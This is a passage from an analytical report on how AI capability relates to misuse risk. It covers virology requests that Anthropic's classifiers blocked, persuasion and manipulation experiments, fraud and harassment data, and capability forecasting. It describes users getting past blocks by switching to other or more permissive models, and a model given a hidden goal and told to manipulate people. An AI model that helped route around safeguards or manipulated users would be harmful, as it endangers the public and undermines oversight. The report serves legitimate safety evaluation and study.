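In the first case, a classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The request came through a platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform later began sending such requests to another company's more permissive model. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged their help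 to be mainly clerical support with study design and data analysis.

The classifiers did not stop the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The proposal aimed to weaken the virus, but knowing which genes protect it could also help someone strengthen it. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins with plausible medical uses. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, so they mostly let this work through.

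Anthropic does not claim that any of these working scientists intended harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence supports Anthropic's more cautious description. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

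The cases show that some professional researchers working on dangerous pathogens want help from leading models enough to hide who or where they are. These researchers were using a product with safeguards, so the cases don't show what an untuned model would have given them. Anthropic's estimates of uplift are judgments based on the conversations, because there was no control group. The company chose the five cases as the most notable of those it detected, so their number is a poor guide to how common such work is. Since these users had scientific training, and some had access to high-containment laboratories, the trials with novices give little indication of how much a model without refusals would help people like them.

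## Experiments on persuasion, propaganda and fraud

Propaganda, scams and harassment depend more on fluent writing than on expert knowledge, and language models could already write fluently in 2020. Researchers can measure persuasion more directly than help with weapons, by having people read a model's arguments and checking whether their opinions change. The four largest experiments described below had about 132,000 participants in total, whereas the largest laboratory trial in biology had 153.

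### GPT-3 as a propagandist's assistant

In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried GPT-3, a base model, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. According to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, GPT-3 was best at writing many short messages on a theme such as climate change denial, which took little human help. It also wrote longer stories from a headline, and did so more consistently after fine-tuning. It was reasonably good at rewriting news articles from a different point of view, though that part of the study was small. It easily imitated the style of QAnon posts, but it was unclear how potential followers would react to the imitations.

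The other two tasks were about influencing particular audiences. Within minutes, a person working with GPT-3 could produce credible messages aimed at racial or religious groups, and the model used stereotypes and racist language in them. The researchers also surveyed people about withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. The percentage who opposed the sanctions doubled after respondents read five short messages by GPT-3.

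People chose which of GPT-3's messages to use, so the survey tested a person and a model working together. A real propagandist would also pick the best messages, so the survey is a fair test of the threat, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do alone.

CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help people run much larger disinformation campaigns but wouldn't replace the people running them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes CSET's judgment that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety" of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a disinformation campaign during the 2016 US election. GPT-3 tended to lose focus and take extreme positions, but those faults matter less in disinformation than in most other writing.

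### Single messages from 24 models

CSET tested only one model, so its study couldn't show whether a more capable one would be more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models. Two were commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and the other 22 were open base models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers instruction-tuned all 22 on the same 10,000 examples, from which they had removed any refusals, so these were helpful-only models.

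Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of 10 US political issues, 720 in total. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a message written by a person, or nothing. Everyone then rated their support for a position from 0 to 100.

A message from a model of average size raised support by 5.77 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 2.9 points more persuasive (1.26 × ln 10), with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.3.

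Persuasiveness shows sharply diminishing returns to model size. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters would add 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 would take 700 billion parameters. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than the far smaller Qwen1.5-7B, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the reason by scoring each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the side it was assigned. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect. Message length, reading level and moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict persuasiveness either.

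This suggests that larger models persuaded more people mainly because they more often wrote what the researchers had asked for. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further in this way. But the researchers could not vary the score separately from other differences between models, and they advise caution about this explanation. In the 2024 paper, they wrote that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of single messages, but they changed this to "may not much increase" in the version published the next year, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025).

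Other research found that the weakest models are much less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study by Durmus et al. in which Claude 3's arguments were nearly as effective as human ones, while those of the small Claude Instant 1.2 were significantly less effective.

### Size and later training in conversations

Unlike a single message, a chatbot can respond to a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which 19 models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their opinions before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

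Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. By contrast, Argyle et al. (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no evidence that interaction was much more persuasive than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues had a very large sample, so the gain they found is unlikely to be due to chance.

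The table shows how much various changes added to the persuasive effect of a conversation, in percentage points.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, same later training | 1.83 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
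| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when their later training was the same, with a 95% interval of 1.42 to 2.25 points for the estimated increase. Among commercial models, which differ in both size and training, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. The March version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger.

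The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from 100 times the compute. Later training can therefore matter more than size. But later training is also one of the main ways developers improve general capability, so this result doesn't show that persuasiveness is independent of capability.

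The gain per tenfold increase for conversations isn't directly comparable with the larger figure for single messages, because the single-message study measured size by parameters and the conversation study by training compute. The single-message study also included much smaller models, some of which could barely write a coherent argument, and including them would make its trend steeper.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect. They had more success with a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, the same as the August version of GPT-4o.

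In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg said that further training can make even tiny, easily obtained models as persuasive as huge commercial ones. That is slightly misleading, because the reward model used to select replies was a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist with only a small model would need to find or train another good reward model. The result still shows that using the largest models isn't the only way to get persuasive AI.

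### The cost in accuracy

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The March version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August version, which was less persuasive. Adding the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

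The false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore gain little by asking for lies, but audiences still hear more false statements as models become more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

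### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. One comparison concerned whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. People either talked to a chatbot that argued in favor or watched a video of up to a minute in which a person argued the same case. The chatbots raised the share in favor by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5.

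An earlier experiment in a similar setting, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. This is plausible, but the comparison with the video doesn't show it, since a conversation lasts longer and lets the model respond to what a person says.

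Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline. GPT-4.1 was about as persuasive as Grok 4 in August, whereas its successor GPT-5 was about a third more persuasive than Grok 4 in November. The Claude and Gemini models also widened their leads over Grok 4. This is some evidence that newer models really became more persuasive, but the estimates are uncertain, and the November chatbots always argued against the participant's existing opinion, which the August ones did not. Differences in training could also explain the gains.

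Chen, Kalla and Le also used the same kind of information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit, which casts doubt on the general advice to use facts. The prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0, so the best way to make a model persuasive apparently depends on the model.

These were released models with safety tuning, but they almost never refused to argue for a political position. None refused in August, and Claude refused once in November. Their results should therefore be close to those of helpful-only versions. Kowal and colleagues similarly found that leading models in August 2025 nearly always tried to persuade people of controversial opinions and conspiracy theories. The models did so less often on clearly harmful topics, so tests of released models could underestimate how well the models can write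 extremist propaganda.

### What companies report about manipulation

Google DeepMind defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason, for example through guilt, fear or false urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments.

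In conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when told to do so and in 8.8% when not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Manipulative language is therefore a poor measure of influence, at least on this subject. The results also varied by country and topic. On health, the model without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

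Google uses a smaller version of this test before releasing models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 people in which Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changing beliefs, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of people changed their minds after reading the cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so after talking to the model. Google judged both models below its alert threshold.

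xAI uses a word game called MakeMeSay, in which one model has up to 15 turns to get another to say a secret word before saying it itself. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from before safeguards were in place.

| Models compared | Another ability | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | Hard hacking challenges solved: 6 of 12, then 11 of 12 | No significant change |
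| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | AI research tasks, relative to a human solution: 1.04, then 1.27 | Highest odds ratio: 3.6, then 3.6 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 | Hacking challenges solved: 43%, then 53% | MakeMeSay games won: 13%, then 8% |

In each case, measured manipulation didn't improve even though another ability did, but the tests may not be sensitive enough to detect an improvement. With a few hundred people talking to each Gemini model, a trial could easily miss a rise from 30% to 36% in the share who change their minds. MakeMeSay is even less informative, because tricking a small model into saying a word is very different from influencing a person. Grok 4.20's poor score on this word game is therefore weak evidence for xAI's conclusion that the model doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

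These results are also no longer the latest. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card dates from October 2026.

Google's safety report also includes an outside test of about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy. The testers found a low rate of overtly harmful responses from an early version of Gemini 3 Pro. Kowal and colleagues, however, found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request to argue for an extreme position. The two groups may have used very different prompts, and a calmly worded argument for an extreme position may not count as "overtly harmful". A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't write propaganda.

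### Fraud and harassment

There is much less evidence on fraud than on politics. Of these experiments, Akbulut and colleagues' finance task is the closest to fraud. Participants thought they were testing an investment platform, and the model argued for one of two invented funds. They could then keep a small bonus or invest it in the strategy they had chosen. People who had talked to the model were significantly more likely to invest than those who had read the cards, whether or not the model had instructions to manipulate them.

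This shows that a chatbot can influence what people do with real money, at least when the amount is about a dollar, but not that it could persuade someone to send their savings to a stranger. In the political and health tasks, the model changed people's opinions but had no significant effect on whether they gave up part of their bonus, so persuading people to give up money seems to be harder than changing their opinions.

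A direct test of phishing would have to count how many people click, reply or hand over information, and compare the model's messages with those of experienced human fraudsters. The red teamers judged that GPT-4, a 2022 model, was not a ready-made improvement on existing phishing. Their judgment is a poor guide to current models, which can also search for information and carry on a long exchange.

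There is even less evidence on harassment. GPT-4-early could already write a threatening letter, and the smallest model Anthropic red-teamed was about as easy to provoke into harmful replies as the largest. Harassment was probably the first harm in this report to stop depending on capability.

More recent figures mostly measure how often models comply with harmful requests. xAI reports a violation rate of 30% for Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm, whose tasks include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The rate was close to zero for harmful requests in ordinary chat. Refusal training seems to have worked less well when the model was carrying out tasks than when it was answering questions. The 30% combines several kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how often the model would help with harassment specifically. It also doesn't measure how much the help would affect a victim.

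xAI reports one link between willingness and capability. In a separate test with standing instructions that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the newer model's better ability to follow instructions.

### Why persuasion may improve more slowly

Persuasiveness increases with general capability, but the gains have been small compared with those in hacking. One reason is that even a 7-billion-parameter model can write a clear 200-word argument, and more elegant prose doesn't necessarily make it more convincing. Another is that writing a short political message doesn't involve the long chain of steps that can make exploit-building improve suddenly.

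People also limit how persuasive a model can be. A flawed program responds the same way to the same input every time, but a person may be tired, uninterested or firmly committed to an opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that human psychology sets hard limits on persuasion. If these theories are right, even a far more capable model might not do much better than the best current ones.

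A propagandist's main difficulty may be getting people to listen. The participants in these experiments were paid, and it is unclear how many people would argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes without payment. A campaign's total effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average effect on each. In the conversation study, a written message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so a campaign would do better with messages if it could get two people to read one for every person willing to talk.

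The evidence is mixed on whether tailoring arguments to the individual, often treated as the main danger of AI persuasion, makes them more persuasive. In the conversation study, tailoring never added more than one point, even when the model knew a person's age, ideology and party. Argyle et al. also found little benefit, but other researchers have found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile work significantly better. Tailoring may matter more in fraud, where a convincing message often depends on facts about the victim's job or family.

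Models have improved slowly at writing and arguing persuasively, but this may not be true of running a whole campaign. A campaign has to create accounts, choose audiences, respond to events and keep its story consistent for weeks, which is closer to the long tasks at which models have improved quickly. In Anthropic's simulated influence campaign, for example, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored well above that of Mythos 5. CSET thought in 2021 that no autonomous system could replace a whole propaganda organisation. Newer models may be changing that, even if each message they write is hardly more persuasive than before.

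### Small effects on many people

A small average effect can matter in a large population. If a campaign reached 10 million voters and changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that mild effects are worth studying because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

But the effects measured in experiments probably can't be multiplied by the population in this way. Most people would ignore the message, and more than half of the effect of a conversation had faded after a month. Opposing campaigns can use the same models, so some of their effects would cancel out. Such canceling is less likely where one side controls the media or nobody notices the campaign.

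The argument is stronger for fraud, because nobody is sending equally persuasive messages to undo the harm. A fraudster who sends a million messages and deceives one person in 10,000 has 100 victims. If a model makes each message ten times cheaper but no more convincing, the same budget pays for ten million messages and could produce up to 1,000 victims. An experiment that measured only how convincing each message was would show no change.

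## Forecasts checked against results

If harmful ability follows general capability closely enough, researchers should be able to predict which harmful tasks a model could help with before anyone trains it. Several groups have published forecasts or trend lines since 2022, and enough time has passed to check some of them against results.

### Smooth averages and sudden skills

The case for predictability starts with loss, a model's average error when it predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is zero if that probability was 1, and large if it was close to 0.

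Loss falls in a very regular way as developers increase a model's size, its training data and its training compute together. For compute, the relationship is a power law:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to existing models. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a developer can extend the line to predict the loss of a model that doesn't exist yet. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. The line must flatten eventually, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle.

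In *Predictability and Surprise*, Ganguli and colleagues argue that a model's specific abilities are unpredictable even though loss falls predictably as models grow. In their clearest example, three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% (guessing scores 25%), and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

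Ganguli and colleagues compare a language model's average performance to the weather over a season, which is easier to forecast than next Tuesday's temperature. Any single task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so ability at that task can change a great deal without visibly affecting the model's average performance. They warn that harmful abilities could appear in the same way. They add that an ability may go unnoticed until someone gives the model the right input, and people can't forecast an ability they haven't thought of.

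### Jumps that come from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's chance of reasoning correctly may rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

The arithmetic is the same as for the hypothetical 20-step exploit. These are the success rates for a task with ten equally hard steps, all of which the model must get right.

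| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The left column rises in equal steps, while most of the rise in the right column comes at the end. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that this rise looks even more sudden if researchers test only a few models. To someone who tested only the 50% and 90% models, the ability would seem to appear all at once.

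This explains part of the addition result, but probably not all of it. If a sum has three digits and the model must get each one right, 8% accuracy corresponds to about 43% per digit, and 80% to about 93%. The models below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%, which would be below 22% per digit. These figures assume the digits are equally hard, which they aren't, but a rise from 43% to 93% between two neighbouring model sizes is still a large improvement.

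*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) directly tests the reply. The researchers gave MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, to copies of models saved during training. Besides accuracy, they measured two quantities that can change gradually: the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the squared distance between its probabilities and the correct ones. All three measures improved abruptly once the model's loss fell below a certain level. The scoring explanation therefore fits long tasks better than exam questions, because a multiple-choice question has no series of steps whose probabilities must be multiplied.

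The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions another kind of jump that remains even with better scoring. When researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups instead of clustering around an average. The ability grows gradually when averaged over many runs, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once and gets a result from one group or the other.

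For harmful tasks, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an exploit that is 90% finished doesn't give an attacker access to a computer. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argue that gradual measures are easier to predict, but they don't object to all-or-nothing scores. A forecaster could therefore predict the accuracy of each step and calculate the success rate for the whole task from that, but small errors would compound. For a ten-step task, a forecast that each step will succeed between 80% and 90% of the time means an overall success rate anywhere from 11% to 35%.

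### Trends in hacking

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the expert time at which AISI estimates the model would succeed on 80% of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) arrived. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second.

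The next two models that AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them. AISI can't say how far above the trends the models were, because its longest task is 12 hours and they rarely failed. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models look weaker than they are.

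AISI never offered its curve as a prediction, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. But people do plan by such curves, and AISI's checks would have encouraged them to rely on this one. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate didn't depend on one unusual model. That check couldn't establish whether future models would follow the same trend. Epoch AI's separate hacking index also put both models ahead of its trend.

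METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first estimated that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every 7 months, or growing about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or growth of roughly 10 times a year. METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to go on.

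Poor measurement probably isn't the main reason for these revisions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the software data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remains untested.

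The more likely reason is that developers changed how they train models. On three of the four measures it examined, Epoch AI found that general capabilities began improving faster around when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no such speedup. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits. To predict hacking ability correctly in early 2024, a forecaster would have had to foresee the new training method and guess that it would improve hacking.

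### What experts expected in biology

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events. FRI asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about AI and biological weapons, including when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, SecureBio's test of practical virology.

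Most participants did not expect a model to outperform a top team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already matched one by April 2025, within months of the survey. Matching a team is less than outperforming it, but the best models have since reached nearly three times the average expert's score, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late.

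The survey also asked about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with over 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on VCT. AI did match the top team, so one might expect later estimates to be closer to 1.5%.

In a later survey by Parry and colleagues, also at FRI, 77 forecasters still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though their definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different panels, and some members of the second may not have known about o3's result. The experts in the first survey may also have overestimated how much a test score would worry people once a model achieved it. The outcome in 2028 will hardly settle which figure was better, because such an epidemic is very unlikely at either level of risk.

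Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices attempted three core virology tasks. These forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction.

| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
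| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The whole panel's forecast for people with access to models was about five times too high. Virologists had the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory even without a model. They expected models to improve novices' results by a third, while the superforecasters expected a doubling. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could partly be due to chance.

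Experts' forecasts were far too late for the test result and too early for practical help, most likely because they treated the two as more closely connected than they are. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

### The break in pretraining loss

Even loss has recently stopped following its old trend over time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's own measurements of how well its base models predict text. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Companies rarely release such figures. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models hadn't trained on.

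Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range around this central estimate as four to ten.

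The power law relates loss to compute, not time, so a faster decline over time doesn't contradict it. Loss can fall faster because a developer spends more on training or finds better methods. In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the fast decline might end when the backlog runs out. According to Techkoll, METR interprets Anthropic's loss figures, released in December, as also falling faster in 2026, though less clearly. If that is right, OpenAI's backlog is probably not the whole explanation.

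The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord has this concern and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between models. But that change came long before 2026, so it more likely affected the slope of the earlier trend than created the break.

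It matters more for forecasting harmful abilities that loss misses many gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

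GPT-4o matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and o3 matched a top team. Someone forecasting from loss alone would have expected almost no difference between the two models.

A general capability index would have captured the arrival of reasoning models better, but it can miss other changes. According to Techkoll, two such indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so scores can rise without much change in loss, and loss can fall without much change in scores. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at hacking while its composite score hardly changed.

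*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure, all of which Pachocki acknowledges. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it has little connection to tests that people can act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The second weakness is the most serious for forecasting harm, because a loss figure doesn't show whether a model can build an exploit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

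### Forecasting rare harmful answers

Forecasts have worked better on the narrower question of how often one finished model will give harmful answers when many more people use it. A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts, but users send popular models billions, and some of those might get a harmful answer even if no test prompt did.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to estimate this. A model's answers vary, so the same prompt can fail to elicit harmful content a hundred times and then succeed. They therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one answer to it contains the harmful content. Two prompts that both failed might have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. A record of successes and failures would treat them the same, but p shows how likely each is to succeed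 on another try.

They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the mathematics of extreme values allows only three patterns for the highest values in a large sample. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, in which the score of the most dangerous prompt among n prompts grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

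ψ(n) = c + d × ln n

They estimate c and d from the ten highest-scoring test prompts, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is two thirds in this invented example.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the most dangerous prompt | Its chance of a harmful answer |
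|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

A tester who tried each of the first thousand prompts once would very probably get no harmful answer, but the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 would get one about an eighth of the time.

To check the method, the researchers had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write many prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two safety-tuned Claude models and the base models behind them. They used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

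Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the misses must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimating the danger is the more serious mistake, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

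The method can also estimate the chance that at least one answer is harmful when each prompt is tried once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But an answer can contain the right term and still be useless, so even this test measures something closer to willingness than competence.

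The main weakness is the assumption that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Attackers change their approach when something fails, and the researchers didn't test this. They also never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Because the method treats the model as fixed, it doesn't help predict what the next model will be able to do.

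### Averages, direction and timing

The successful forecasts have mostly concerned averages, such as loss as a function of compute, or many repetitions of the same thing, such as the most dangerous prompt in a larger sample. The direction of change has also been fairly predictable, and forecasts that models would get better at hacking and virology questions were right. Forecasts of when a particular ability would arrive, or how big the next improvement would be, have been poor. Forecasts of practical help in a laboratory missed in the opposite direction from forecasts of test scores.

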